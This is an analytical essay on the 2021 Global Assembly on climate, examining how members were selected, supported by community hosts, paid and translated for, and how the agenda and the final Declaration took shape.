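A person's chance of joining the assembly was the chance that the first lottery put a point nearby, multiplied by the chance that the host there recruited them and the chance that the second lottery picked them from the host's candidates. Flanigan and colleagues call this overall chance, from population to panel, the "end-to-end" probability.

If every step were random, everyone would have a nearly equal chance of being chosen. For someone with 10 million people living within 200 kilometres, the chance of a point falling in that area is about 13%, ignoring the cap on countries. If the host picks six of the 10 million at random, this person's chance of being one of them is about 1 in 1.7 million. The second lottery then gives each of the six an average chance of 1 in 6. Multiplying the three gives 1 in 78 million, the same as sharing 100 seats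 among 7.8 billion people. The local population cancels out because people in a crowded region are more likely to have a point nearby but also compete with more neighbours. The number of candidates cancels out too.

Suppose instead that the host recruits through personal contacts and considers only 500 people whom its staff know directly or through friends. Each of the 500 now has about a 1 in 3,900 chance of being chosen, which is 20,000 times the average, while the other 9,999,500 people have no chance.

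Organisers can calculate the first chance from the population map, and selection software can calculate the last. For an assembly in Michigan, Flanigan and colleagues helped organisers turn LEXIMIN's output into 1,000 numbered panels and draw the winning number with lottery machines. Every volunteer could count the panels they were on. Nobody can calculate the middle chance for the 2021 assembly, because even a host that knocked on doors as instructed would have covered only a few of the neighbourhoods it could recruit from, and would have met mainly people who were at home and willing to talk.

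National assemblies have a similar problem, since typically only 2 to 5% of the people invited respond. But their organisers invite people at random, so the bias comes from who accepts. The Global Assembly had that bias too, plus a second one because the hosts chose whom to ask.

Quotas correct such biases only in the traits they cover. If graduates are twice as common in the pool as in the population, a quota on education brings their share back down. No quota covered ties to non-governmental organisations (NGOs). If 5% of the population had such ties but 40% of the candidates did, roughly 40% of a group that matched every target in the table would still have them, unless the quotas on other traits happened to lower the figure.

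The quota on climate attitudes helped somewhat, because it stopped hosts from filling the assembly with environmentalists, but it could not account for subtler differences. People who know NGO staff may be more confident in meetings than their neighbours, or more willing to trust the experts an NGO invites. Members' ties to their hosts could also matter, because hosts went on to support the members they had recruited and often interpreted for them.

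Curato and colleagues offer two readings of hosts recruiting acquaintances. The first is that this is a flaw, because it favours people with social connections and goes against the fairness that justifies a lottery. The second is that the flaw lies partly in the idea of an impersonal lottery. In some close-knit communities, people call a colleague or an acquaintance a friend, and everyone knows everyone, so a host will inevitably recruit people it knows. The evaluators ask whether a good lottery has to be impersonal.

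The second reading is right about villages, but it explains only some of the cases. The host who avoided the streets of a Latin American city had plenty of strangers nearby but was afraid of them. A host in a close-knit village could in principle recruit up to 200 kilometres away, where few people would know them, but most hosts had neither the time nor the money to travel that far. A host who knows every family in a village can still choose at random, by writing their names on slips of paper and drawing six. Everyone drawn would be an acquaintance, but friendship with the host would not improve any villager's chances. Curato and colleagues recommend that future organisers use the hosts' experience to adapt recruitment to local conditions, and a village draw would be a cheap way to do this. It would not help the host in the city, who would need a safer way to reach strangers.

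## How community hosts brought offline people into online meetings

The second lottery gave places to people who could not have attended by themselves. The assembly met by video call on Zoom. In 2021, 2.9 billion people were still offline, most of them in rural areas, according to the *Report on the implementation of the strategic plan and activities* from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. A lottery open only to people who could already join a video call would have excluded all of them, about 37% of the world's population.

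Curato and colleagues regard meeting online as the only reasonable option that year. Many countries still had pandemic travel bans, and flying a hundred people to one place would have cost more and added emissions. The organisers relied on community hosts to supply what members lacked. Under the Global Assembly's terms of reference, hosts had to provide a device and broadband where necessary, and a companion who would interpret and help with the software. If a member could not read, the host also had to record the learning materials as audio. Full grants of $3,500 to 100 hosts would come to $350,000, or 36% of the money the organisers raised.

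### What each session required

A member with no internet at home needed a working device, electricity, a connection, a safe room, a way of getting there and back, and a companion. If any of these was missing, the member could not take part. Suppose each of the six was available 95% of the time, independently of the others. All six would be available for 0.95⁶, or about 74%, of sessions, so the member would miss about five of the 20. For the member to miss only one, each would have to be available about 99% of the time.

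*Democratic Innovations, Vital Experiences and Vulnerabilities* (Veloso, 2024), a doctoral thesis by the evaluation team's former notetaker, gives the most detailed account of how well these arrangements worked. It draws largely on the same interviews as the Canberra evaluation. Of the 14 assembly members it covers, eight had trouble with their internet connection and five lost power during the assembly. About half lacked either a suitable device or the skills to use the software. The evaluators had sought out people in difficult circumstances, so these problems were probably less common in the assembly as a whole.

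Hosts lent tablets, cameras and microphones, and some kept their offices open late because members had no connection at home. Other members relied on family or neighbours. A fisherman in his sixties from Southeast Asia, whom Veloso calls Lee, joined from home on his spouse's laptop and used his son's generator when the power failed. Daniela, a hairdresser in Latin America, often had to go to a neighbour's house to get online. One person in the Central Circle remembered trying to find backup generators for people.

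Members could see these differences on their screens. Jin, a 29-year-old from East Asia, noticed another member taking part outdoors in a strong wind. Jin felt sad about it and thought the organisers should have found that person a better place to sit.

Once online, members also had to learn how to take part. In the first session, they drew a childhood dream, held the drawing up to the camera, learned a set of hand signals, and placed seven generations of their family on a timeline in Miro, an online whiteboard. Many had never used Zoom or Miro, and one called Miro a "real struggle". A member in South Asia left all of this to her host and said, laughing, "I just open my mouth to talk."

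Hosts also helped members between sessions. Some gave one-to-one tutorials that related the expert talks to local conditions. One gave vitamins to a member who stayed up late for meetings and got up early for work. Another, in Latin America, bought a T-shirt and jeans for a man who felt too badly dressed to appear at a global event.

The Global Assembly's *Facilitation Guide of the 2021 Core Assembly* states that 100 members started and 98 finished. One left after the opening session and the other at the end of October. The organisers' main report counts only 99 members, probably because it leaves out the one who attended a single session.

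The hosts deserve much of the credit for keeping 98 people through 68 hours of meetings, though not all 98 attended every session. The Global Assembly's summary of its report gives no attendance figures for individual sessions. Martha, a retired woman in Latin America, missed some meetings because she might have had Covid-19 and could not travel to her host's equipment. Maria, a 62-year-old cook from the same region, missed the last Saturday because her translator had Covid-19. She said going alone would have been useless because nobody would have understood her. Members voted on the final text of their declaration that day, so Maria appears to have missed the final vote even though she counts as having completed the assembly.

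### Why evening meetings were difficult

The Saturday plenaries began at noon UTC, which the organisers had calculated was the most convenient time across the members' time zones. In October, that is 5 a.m. in California, 9 a.m. in São Paulo, 5.30 p.m. in Delhi and 8 p.m. in Beijing. A plenary lasted three hours, so members in China finished at 11 p.m.

Breakout groups met on Tuesdays, Wednesdays and Thursdays. The organisers grouped people from nearby time zones and used at least ten time slots, which fell between late afternoon and late evening local time. Many members of this worldwide assembly were not free then, although organisers of online assemblies often choose evenings because they expect people to be free after work.

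Maria worked nights in a restaurant kitchen. For each session she left work and rode twelve kilometres by motorbike taxi to the next village, where her host and translator were waiting, then rode back to finish her shift. She told her interviewer that this was neither uncomfortable nor dangerous, but she noticed that other members could take part from home, including one she remembered as having a garden and a pool.

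Chima, a subsistence farmer in a conflict zone in Central Africa, could not go out at night because of a curfew. His translator brought him the equipment by motorbike and stayed until morning, because the sessions ended too late for a safe journey home. This arrangement, which the organisers had not planned, got Chima into the meetings, but power cuts and a poor connection still kept him from following some of the evening discussions.

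Family disapproval made it difficult for Priya, a 30-year-old seamstress in South Asia, to take part. She lived with her extended family in a small house with no room for a translator, so she travelled to a place her host had arranged, in a rickshaw taxi that the assembly paid for. Her brother-in-law asked her husband why she left her children and came home so late, and said this was not good for a woman. She read the learning materials at night, after cooking, washing up and helping her children with their homework.

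Farmers, fishers and others who start work early slept less during the assembly. Organisers of national assemblies usually pay members enough to take time off, but this works best for people with secure jobs and predictable hours. A casual worker who misses a day may not be hired again, and a farmer who misses one at the wrong time may lose a season's crop. Curato and colleagues conclude that redesigning an assembly cannot remove this constraint.

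That is true of insecure work in general, but the timetable made it worse. The organisers wanted a text ready for COP26, so members had about 12 hours of meetings a week in October. The successor assembly of 2026 spread 42 hours over seven weeks, or six hours a week. A member who could spare two evenings a week but not four could have coped much better with the later schedule.

The organisers could also have asked members when they were free, as the evaluators recommend. In 2021 they set the time slots in consultation with the cluster facilitators and the governance committee. A time has to suit everyone in a breakout group, along with their companions, the facilitator and the notetaker, so the more closely organisers follow individual timetables, the less freely they can mix people from different countries.

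### Equal pay and unequal costs

Each member received $600, according to Curato and colleagues, although the terms of reference had set the stipend at $700. For 68 hours of meetings, $600 comes to about $8.80 an hour, somewhat above the US federal minimum wage. Most members earned less than $10 a day, and even at that rate $600 would take 60 days to earn.

A flat rate is easy to administer and values everyone's time equally. The organisers likewise did not vary staff pay by location. But one cluster facilitator doubted that equal pay was fair to the members, because "people don't necessarily live the same life". In war zones and badly connected areas, members spent part of the stipend on equipment or a secure place to meet. Suppose one member joined from home and spent nothing, while another spent $200 on equipment and travelled for an hour each way to all 20 sessions. The first would earn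 $8.80 an hour. The second would keep $400 for 108 hours of meetings and travel, or $3.70 an hour.

Curato and colleagues consider both the cost of living and the cost of taking part in deciding what compensation is fair, but the two often call for opposite adjustments. Adjusting for the cost of living would mean paying a farmer in the Congo less than a teacher in Belgium, while adjusting for the cost of taking part would usually mean paying the farmer more. The evaluators leave open whether equal compensation is fair.

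The simplest answer is to pay everyone the same for their time and cover their expenses separately. The organisers had intended something like this, since hosts were supposed to provide devices and internet access from their share of the grant so that members would not have to spend their stipends on them. The equal stipend was therefore less of a problem than the expenses members ended up paying themselves.

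The stipend compensated people for their time and could also help them get time off work. When Maria asked her employers to let her leave during her shift, she told them she would be paid, and they agreed. She used the money to build a gate for her house.

### Late and missing payments

The organisers sent the money to the hosts, who paid the members. It often arrived late. Ordinary transfers were slow or difficult in parts of the world with little access to the international financial system. In authoritarian countries, cluster facilitators had to get legal advice on how to pay hosts, because official approval for this kind of online activity takes at least a year.

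Payment delays mattered partly because the organisers had chosen hosts whom local people trusted. A host in Western Asia had promised a member payment by a certain date and felt that the delay damaged their reputation. The host could not find out who was responsible, because one person claimed to be in charge of everything but questions about money went to somebody else. Late payment also hurts most where taking part is expensive, because members have to pay for things like taxis before the money arrives.

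Curato and colleagues found isolated cases of members who did not receive their stipend, and of hosts who failed to pass on reimbursements for technical expenses. The core delivery team had assured members several times that everyone would get their money. The terms of reference also required hosts to send proof of payment, but this proof came from the same people who might have kept the money. Someone who spoke the member's language could have phoned them to check.

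A consortium of organisations ran the assembly, and none had separate responsibility for grievances, so members had no independent body to complain to. Cluster facilitators proposed an oversight committee that members could contact directly if they lost trust in a host. The committee would help only if members could reach it without the host, and many would need a phone number and someone who spoke their language to do that.

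### Depending on one host

Every member the evaluators interviewed said their host had provided the technical support they needed. Many spoke warmly of the people who helped them, and some made friends with their translators. One host comforted a member after a death in the family. Organisers in Europe probably couldn't have given this kind of help from a distance, and Chima and Maria probably couldn't have taken part without it.

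Members who spoke no English or had no internet connection relied on their host for almost everything. The host organisation had recruited them, and it now connected them to the meetings, interpreted for them or found someone who did, explained the materials and paid them. If they fell out with the host, they could lose all of this. Few people in that position would complain about a missing reimbursement during the assembly.

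Hosts also had opportunities to influence members. The organisers told them not to, and under their guidelines facilitators were to remind hosts of their role if they overstepped it in a meeting. Nobody could observe the tutorials between sessions in the same way. Someone with little schooling may need a local person to explain a talk about carbon budgets, and explaining it well means choosing what to stress and which examples to use. A host from an environmental organisation could easily pass on its opinions without meaning to.

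Members' dependence on their hosts was worth accepting in 2021, because many could not otherwise have taken part. Organisers could still reduce it by sharing some of the host's tasks among more people or organisations, as the Global Assembly's own report recommends. The most useful change would be to have someone else handle payments and complaints. A second translator on call would also help. If each translator were available 95% of the time, independently of the other, both would be unavailable for only one session in 400. A remote replacement could have interpreted for Maria on the last Saturday if someone else had opened the room, but could not have lent her a computer.

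### Low-tech remedies

Some of the best solutions in 2021 were improvised and inexpensive. In some breakout groups, most participants joined by mobile phone, on which a large whiteboard is hard to read, so facilitators replaced the Miro whiteboard with simpler visuals. Members lost the text on the Miro boards that software had translated into their own languages, but that text was of little use to people who could not read well or whose screens were too small to show it.

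Hosts and facilitators also made good use of the messaging app WhatsApp. Some hosts typed translations into group chats during meetings so that members could follow. On 16 November, one breakout group had to compare the results of COP26 with the members' declaration. An English-speaking member objected that others had not had the same chance to follow the news, and the facilitator let everyone think about the comparison and reply later in the group's chat.

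Letting people reply later also helps when the power is unreliable, since someone whose electricity fails in the evening can answer the next morning. People who find writing difficult can send voice messages. WhatsApp would not have worked everywhere, since China blocks it, but the same approach is possible with other messaging apps.

Curato and colleagues want organisers to design the whole process around the most disadvantaged participants. They propose a "sensitivity test" once organisers know who the members are. The 2021 organisers had tested their methods in pilot assemblies called Deliberative Labs, but could not learn from them what would go wrong in a particular member's home. Organisers who passed such a test would treat power cuts and weak connections as normal conditions rather than emergencies.

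To follow this advice, organisers might run discussions that work by voice alone, send recorded talks in advance on a memory card, and keep votes open for a day or two. With a longer voting period, Maria could have voted on the declaration despite her translator's illness. Video is still worth offering, as long as nobody needs it to speak or vote. At least six of Veloso's 14 interviewees counted appearing on screen with people from other countries among their most memorable experiences. Priya, who until then had seen foreigners only on television, secretly recorded some of the calls because her family would not believe her.

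## How speech and documents were translated

Members of the Global Assembly spoke at least 13 languages, and 64% of them needed a translator, according to Curato and colleagues. The organisers chose English as the exchange language, so all translation went into or out of English. When a Burmese speaker addressed a Korean speaker, one translator put the words into English and another put the English into Korean. Translating directly between 13 languages would require translators for 78 language pairs, but 12 pairs are enough if English is one of the 13 and everything passes through it.

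The true number of languages was probably higher than 13. Members came from 49 countries, and the Global Assembly's executive summary gives the figure of 13 for the separate community assemblies, so someone may have confused the two.

Cluster facilitators, community hosts, breakout facilitators and notetakers all had to know English. Most facilitators (62%) and notetakers (85%) came from outside Europe and North America, so many were probably working in a second language too. In a poor rural area, a host organisation with English-speaking staff is likely to be an NGO with foreign partners, so the requirement probably strengthened the bias towards NGO networks in recruitment. One host described the assembly to candidates as "a class in English with the best people". Some candidates hesitated to join because they spoke no English, until their hosts promised them a translator.

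### From a member's words to the shared record

Suppose a farmer tells her breakout group, in Hindi, how the rains have changed. The Global Assembly's facilitation guide sets out most of what happens next:

1. She says one or two sentences and pauses.
2. Her translator, who usually sits beside her, repeats them in English.
3. The other translators put the English into their own members' languages.
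4. The facilitator may restate her point in different words, which gives translators and the notetaker a second chance to catch it.
5. The notetaker types it in English on the group's online whiteboard, where software translates the note into the members' languages.
6. After the session, the notetaker copies the notes into a shared spreadsheet. Editors combine similar comments from all 20 groups into one draft.
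7. At a later session, the facilitator reads the draft aloud in English, the translators put it into the members' languages, and the members comment or vote.

The editors used templates to record which comments went into each statement, according to the Global Assembly's account of the process. But the templates began with the notetaker's English, so they could not show what the farmer's translator had left out. Facilitators recorded the sessions for research, and a Hindi speaker could have compared a few of the recordings with the notes to find out, with little effort, how much was missing from the notes.

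Members who could read were able to check the whiteboard notes themselves. About a third of members were not fully literate, and most of them would have had to ask their translator what the notetaker had written, even if that translator had misreported their words.

Some arguments also lost force when translated from English. On 26 October, the groups considered an objection to the phrase "Mother Earth" in the draft. The objectors preferred "nature", partly because it is gender-neutral. But the usual word for nature is grammatically feminine in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Hindi, so members who heard the objection in those languages may not have seen the problem.

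### From the booklet to the member

Under the Global Assembly's terms of reference, each host was to bring together at least 20 local people to translate the information booklet into the local language and adapt it to the area. If all 100 hosts had done this, at least 2,000 people would have taken part, more than in all the community assemblies combined. Many hosts probably involved fewer than 20 people.

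Local volunteers can explain an idea in familiar words, but they may not understand the science. Some cluster facilitators found volunteer scientists to translate the expert evidence because it was too difficult for the hosts' translators. Curato and colleagues doubt that even a term as basic as "climate crisis" translates easily everywhere. The question used to sort candidates by their views on climate contained a similar term, asking whether climate change was "a global crisis".

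The translations were due on 20 September, a week before the second lottery. Hosts also had to make recordings for members who could not read, but they did not know which of their candidates would be chosen until the lottery. That left them ten days to make any recordings before the first session on 7 October. Some facilitators told Morán and colleagues that they could not rely on hosts to send members the materials before sessions.

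The expert talks were easier to translate. The Global Assembly's *Resources* page has versions of the talk videos with the transcript inserted at regular intervals, so that a translator can pause the video and read the transcript out in another language.

The need to translate also affected the learning materials. One person in the Central Circle said they were "very text-heavy" because graphs, comics and animations were much harder to put into a translatable form. This did not suit members who struggled to read, because a paragraph about flooding has to be translated and then read aloud to them, while a drawing of a flooded field needs little translation.

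### What translation cost in time

The organisers relied on consecutive translation, in which the speaker stops and waits for the translator. It needs no special equipment, but it takes a lot of time. In a three-hour breakout session, such as the one planned for 16 November, the welcome, break and close left about 145 minutes for discussion. Suppose the facilitator's questions and explanations, with translation, take 25 of those minutes, leaving 120 for five members, three of whom need a translator.

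If translating a sentence takes as long as saying it, a minute of Hindi takes up three minutes of the meeting: one for the original, one for the English, and one for the other translators to pass it on. A minute of English takes up two. If three members speak in other languages, two speak in English, and each speaks for s minutes, the group needs 3 × 3s + 2 × 2s = 13s minutes. In a 120-minute meeting, each member can therefore speak for about nine minutes. The table compares this with other arrangements.

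| Arrangement | Minutes used per minute of speech by a member with a translator | Minutes used per minute of English | Speaking time for each member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone shares a language | none needed | 1 | 24 minutes |
| Translators whisper while others speak English | 2 | 1 | 15 minutes |
| Full consecutive translation | 3 | 2 | 9 minutes |
| Consecutive translation, with translated members' statements cut to a quarter | 1.5 | 2 | 14 minutes |

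(In the first row, the shared language need not be English.)

The last row helps to explain why translators summarised. A member's four-minute story takes up 12 minutes of the meeting when translated in full. Summarising it in one minute of English saves six minutes and gives everyone more turns, but all of that time is saved by cutting what members who need translators can tell the group.

Facilitators could not solve this by giving everyone equal time on the clock. With 24 minutes each, an English speaker would get 12 minutes of speech and a Hindi speaker only eight. To give them equal speaking time, a facilitator would have to make the Hindi speaker's turn one and a half times as long, which the English speakers might well think unfair.

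Translation disrupted short activities the most. On 9 October, the plan gave groups about five minutes to discuss the booklet's first chapter and answer three questions. Even if the facilitator said nothing, full translation would have left each of the five members 23 seconds to speak. One facilitator told Morán and colleagues that by the fourth or fifth session they had begun asking the organisers for more conversation time, because 20 minutes was "definitely not enough" for people with different backgrounds and languages.

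Slower conversation has advantages too. In DemocracyNext's *Do Multilingual Citizens’ Assemblies Work?*, one person praises the pace of interpreted discussion because people cannot interrupt and have to listen from beginning to end. This helps in a group where some members are much more confident than others, but it depends on translators passing on everything a speaker says.

### What went wrong

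Translators often did not convey everything members said. One evaluator noticed that members would talk for a long time and their translators would then "summarise everything in one sentence", leaving out stories and nuance. Sometimes there was no time to say more, and sometimes the member had spoken without pausing and the translator could not remember everything. A member from East Asia complained that the translator had not fully conveyed their ideas and emotions. A host also complained that a translator had simplified a member's account of their life experience.

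These losses mattered because many members had more to contribute from experience than from theory. "Floods are getting worse" is an accurate summary of a story about losing a harvest, but it omits the harvest, which is new to the group, and keeps only what they have already read.

Some translators also added things. A member from South Asia who understood Hindi remembered a woman speaking in Hindi and the man translating for her giving "a different opinion". Facilitators told Morán and colleagues about translators and hosts who passed on answers that members had not given, answered questions themselves or tried to influence the discussion. Some facilitators set limits with the hosts or corrected translations on the spot.

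Nobody knows how often this happened. Morán and colleagues interviewed 19 of the 20 breakout facilitators, so their evidence covers nearly every group. The quality of translation was among the most common worries, but a facilitator or member could catch a false translation only if they understood the original. The man was found out because someone else in the meeting knew Hindi. If the only Burmese speaker in a group had a translator who did the same thing, probably nobody would have noticed.

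Members who spoke no English told the evaluators that they felt intimidated, and that English speakers seemed to be more confident and to dominate the conversation. Facilitators found some of the language in their scripts too complex. Translation and poor connections also made it hard to build a friendly atmosphere. Jokes, for example, stopped being funny when someone had to repeat them four times. One facilitator found it easier to build a friendly relationship outside the meetings, by exchanging WhatsApp messages with a member from Western Asia who spoke no English and sent photographs of the morning's catch.

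Members needed translations to be early as well as accurate. The organisers had asked everyone to watch at least eight hours of COP26 or news about it, which was much easier in English. At the session on 16 November, an English-speaking member objected that others had been less able to follow the news. The group already had a spreadsheet with an automatic translation of the summit's results, but this member thought the others should have had the information a day or two earlier.

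Curato and colleagues cite the episode as an example of an activity designed from an English speaker's perspective. The published plan for that day lists no learning materials, so the spreadsheet may have been added late, which would help explain why members had so little time to read it.

### Political translation and same-language groups

Curato and colleagues recommend common standards for hiring, training and monitoring translators. They also want translators to practise what the sociologist Nicole Doerr calls political translation. Doerr describes the translator as "a disruptive third within deliberation" who, besides translating, intervenes when the discussion puts some participants at a disadvantage. A political translator on 16 November might have stopped the meeting and asked for more time to read the spreadsheet, which an English-speaking member had to do instead.

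A political translator intervenes openly and deals with the conditions of the discussion, such as an unexplained term or a turn that is too short. This role does not permit what the man did when he secretly replaced a woman's opinion on the subject with his own. Organisers could make the distinction clear by having translators announce when they are speaking for themselves, as court interpreters do when they call themselves "the interpreter".

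A greater difficulty in 2021 would have been the translators' ties to the hosts, on whom many members already relied for almost everything. Letting a host's translator also interrupt the meeting on a member's behalf would have made the member depend on the host even more. Political translation would be safer if the translators didn't work for the hosts.

Professional interpreters would be more independent but expensive. Sixty-four members attending 68 hours of meetings would need up to 4,352 hours of interpreting. At an illustrative $50 an hour, this would cost about $218,000, or 22% of the money the organisers raised. Simultaneous interpreters usually work in pairs, which would double the cost. The European Union can afford interpreting on that scale, and one of its citizens' panels had 150 members and covered 24 languages. *The Challenge of Global Deliberative Democracy* concludes from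 a European online dialogue that multilingual discussion in small groups is feasible with the right resources. A civil society project with a budget under a million dollars could more realistically train the translators it already had.

The evaluators also suggest letting people who speak the same or similar languages hold some sessions together, with a facilitator who speaks that language. Translators would then work only for observers and for the report to the plenary. Each member in the example above would have 24 minutes to speak instead of nine.

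In the location lottery, six of the 100 points were in Spanish-speaking countries and seven in Arabic-speaking ones, so same-language sessions would have let those members talk across borders without a translator. But Myanmar, Thailand and Ethiopia had one point each, and their members would probably have had no group to join. China's 18 members could have formed several groups, but these would have been national meetings, which the Global Assembly was supposed to improve on. Same-language sessions are therefore best for studying the materials and preparing what to say, followed by discussions in mixed groups.

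### What machine translation would change

The 2021 assembly used software to translate written text but depended on people to translate speech. Software can now help with speech as well. DemocracyNext's *Lessons from Esch-sur-Alzette's first tech-supported, multilingual citizens' assembly* describes how an assembly in Luxembourg placed a phone on each table. An AI platform from the company Dembrane transcribed the conversation in that table's language, and live translations of the transcripts were available when members and facilitators shared their results.

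The members in Esch worked mainly in Luxembourgish, French and English. Luxembourgish has only a few hundred thousand speakers, so this kind of software can work in smaller languages too. The software helped groups keep and share a record, but some members needed another person's help to follow the conversation. People at the tables interpreted quietly for their neighbours between French and Turkish and between French and Arabic. The worldwide assembly of 2026 also relied on people, with local hosts providing translation for its 105 members, according to the Global Citizens' Assembly.

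Good speech translation software could translate a long statement in full, into several languages at once, with little delay to the group. This would remove the main reason for cutting a story to one sentence. It would also avoid the risk of a translator replacing a member's opinion for personal reasons, although speech software sometimes produces fluent sentences that nobody spoke, especially from noisy recordings. And it could read the notetaker's summary back to members who cannot read, so they could correct the record without asking their translator.

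It is less certain how much of this would reach speakers of low-resource languages, which have little recorded or written material for software to learn from. A member in Madagascar who speaks a regional dialect into a cheap phone, with a generator running nearby, is much harder to translate than a Spanish speaker in a quiet office. The people with the worst translations would then often be those with nobody else in the group who could notice the mistakes.

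Organisers could test the translation software on each member before the first meeting. Members could talk for five minutes on their own phones, and someone who knew both languages could compare each recording with the software's English translation. Members whose speech the software translated badly would get a human translator. Curato and colleagues propose using both software and people for every member, with software translating literally and people explaining the context. Members could also replay what others had said.

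Translation software would have done little to improve the session of 16 November, where members already had an automatic translation. It would not give people more time to prepare, or make a script written for English speakers easier to follow. Members who cannot read would need spoken translation, not captions. Many members would still want someone beside them to explain a carbon budget or help when the connection failed.

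In an assembly on AI, machine translation would create a conflict of interest, because members might be debating whether to restrict an AI company while that company's model translated their criticisms. It would be as if oil companies had supplied the interpreters for the climate assembly. Even if nobody intended it, the model might soften an angry statement about AI, because developers train models to be polite.

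Vocabulary would be difficult too, because "alignment", the usual term for making AI systems act as people intend, has no settled equivalent in many languages. If one group hears a word closer to "obedience" and another hears "agreement", they will be answering different questions. Human translators also make such mistakes, but dozens of translators will make different ones. A single translation model could repeat the same mistake in every group that used the language, and adding more members would not correct it.

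Members would also learn about AI by using it for translation. A member whose words were translated accurately for seven weeks might trust AI more than one whose words were garbled, whatever the experts told them. Organisers could reduce these problems by using models from competing developers, or by running an open model themselves. Either way, they should keep the original recordings and have bilingual people check the passages about AI companies first.

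## Who framed the question, how members deliberated and what they declared

Other people had chosen the assembly's question before the members and their translators first met. Members could answer it however they liked, but most of what they learned about it came from a booklet and talks that a committee of experts had selected.

### Who set the agenda

Members were asked how humanity can address "the climate and ecological crisis in a fair and effective way", and had no say in choosing this question. Sources differ on who chose it. In its account of the process, the Global Assembly credits the Knowledge and Wisdom Committee, the nine experts who advised on evidence. According to the Global Assembly's facilitation guide, however, the committee only "informed decisions" about the question, and Curato and colleagues also describe its role as advisory. An advisory role is more likely, since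 the Central Circle decided on the assembly's strategy and design.

The wording of the question assumed that climate change was a global crisis. During recruitment, about a third of the people who became members had answered "no" when asked whether it was one, and they then spent 68 hours considering how to address it.

Robert Watson, the British scientist who chaired the committee, had also chaired the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and its counterpart for biodiversity. The information booklet drew mainly on these two bodies' reports. The other committee members included a Nigerian petroleum geologist, a Mexican expert in Indigenous knowledge, the ecological economist Julia Steinberger, and Saleemul Huq, who ran a climate research centre in Bangladesh and specialised in how people cope with the effects of climate change. Five of the nine members worked in Europe or the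 United States.

Curato and colleagues, who read the committee's minutes, report that it chose to focus on the next five years rather than the next twenty. This pushed aside degrowth, the idea that rich countries should deliberately produce and consume less. Members heard about "reducing overconsumption" instead. A five-year horizon makes sense to anyone who wants governments to act at once, but it favours measures that fit existing institutions, because nobody can rebuild an economy in that time.

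The committee also chose the speakers and witnesses for October. The evaluators list 18 for the whole assembly, five of whom sat on the committee. Ten of the 18, including all five from the committee, spoke only after assembly members had voted on their text for COP26.

The Central Circle controlled most of the rest. About 85% of the assembly members came from what the evaluators call the majority world, the poorer regions where most people live, but six of the ten people in the Central Circle were based in Europe. One of the ten pointed out that seven of them were white, including five men. Curato and colleagues attribute the imbalance partly to the project's lack of secure funding at the start, which made it depend on people who could take that risk and who already knew foundations that might support it.

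The organisers described their structure as non-hierarchical, but in the cluster facilitators' experience the Central Circle made the decisions, while they could improvise locally and pass on feedback. One described the cluster facilitators as "the face of the Global Assembly", with no part in decision-making. Another hadn't minded having no say in 2021, because only the founders could then picture what a global assembly would look like. For the next assembly, the cluster facilitators wanted a direct say, and one proposed abolishing the distinction between them and the Central Circle.

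The breakout facilitators, who spent the most time with members, also had little influence at first. They received a detailed script for each session and sometimes read its questions word for word. Morán and colleagues interviewed 19 facilitators, only one of whom had joined the group that designed the process. Some didn't know why the organisers had chosen one topic over another, and two didn't know what would happen after the assembly issued its Declaration.

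A shared script was useful because editors could hardly have merged notes from 20 groups that had discussed different things. But a member who wondered why nobody was talking about flood defences would probably have asked the facilitator, who might not have known. Facilitators gradually gained influence over the timing and methods of the sessions by suggesting changes at weekly meetings, but they did not gain influence over the goals.

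### From the booklet to the vote

In the first two weeks, the breakout groups worked through the booklet a chapter or two at a time. They usually read for five to fifteen minutes, or listened while a host read aloud, and then discussed questions such as "How does this make you feel?" Recorded talks by experts began on 19 October, when notetakers also started collecting members' comments for the text that would go to COP26. Members had six sessions over eleven days to get from their first comments to a vote.

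The organisers had first tested their drafting method on a less important text, the assembly's rules for conversation. Members told stories about good conversations they had taken part in and suggested rules. Editors then wrote a draft, and members said what they would change, add or remove. On 16 October the members approved 11 principles.

For each vote, members answered yes, no or undecided and explained their answer in a sentence or two. They sent their votes to the facilitator in private messages, so other members couldn't see them. The votes weren't fully secret, because the facilitator knew how everyone had voted and many members needed a host to type the message. Members voted separately on each statement in the Declaration, and a statement passed with a simple majority. If a statement failed, the editors were to rewrite it in light of the objections and hold another vote.

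No statement failed in the first round. By then the groups had commented on several drafts, and the editors had presumably removed most of what people objected to. Such editing makes a text easier to approve but also tends to make it vaguer.

The organisers' account includes no vote counts. A statement with 50 votes out of 98 would have entered the Declaration on the same terms as a unanimous one. The organisers also wrote an Explanatory Note on members' reasons for approving, opposing or abstaining, which suggests that some statements had opponents.

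### What members declared

Members approved an interim Declaration on 30 October, and some of them presented it in Glasgow two days later. *Global Assembly demands climate action* (2021), an article on the German citizens' assembly website Bürgerrat, summarises it. Members wanted governments to limit warming to 1.5°C, pay for clean energy instead of fossil fuels, introduce carbon taxes, and tackle overpopulation and overconsumption. They wanted the largest emitters to lead and industrialised countries to help poorer ones. They asked for citizens' assemblies to become an integral part of climate decision-making, which was also the organisers' goal.

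The final version, the Global Assembly's *People's Declaration for the Sustainable Future of Planet Earth*, is dated 18 December and has a preamble and seven clauses. The table compares the clauses with what members had discussed or heard beforehand, according to the scripts and the schedule.

| Clause | Main demand | Earlier discussion or talk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone must uphold the Paris Agreement, and citizens should help to monitor it | 19 October: does the world need to fulfil the Paris Agreement? |
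| 2 | Responsibility should depend on countries' and companies' means and past emissions | 19 October: should those who emitted more in the past take more responsibility now? |
| 3 | People at all levels should contribute to climate decisions, especially those most affected | 20 October: are global climate decisions fair? |
| 4 | The Universal Declaration of Human Rights should include a right to a healthy environment | 20 October: should it include this right? |
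| 5 | Nature has rights, and the law must protect it from ecocide | 21 October: a text on the rights of Mother Earth and a talk on ecocide |
| 6 | Schools, governments and social media should teach people about climate change | 11 December: education, a topic members had chosen |
| 7 | The energy transition must be fair and gradual for those with less | 7 and 11 December: energy, a topic members had chosen |

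Between 19 and 21 October, facilitators had raised the subject of each of the first five clauses, mostly through questions that invited a yes. Few people would argue against a right to a healthy environment, which the UN Human Rights Council had recognised on 8 October with 43 of its 47 members in favour and none against. The first five clauses are therefore better evidence of what assembly members would accept than of what they would have proposed. The match between questions and clauses doesn't prove that members just went along with the script, because any agenda has to raise something and they could have said no.

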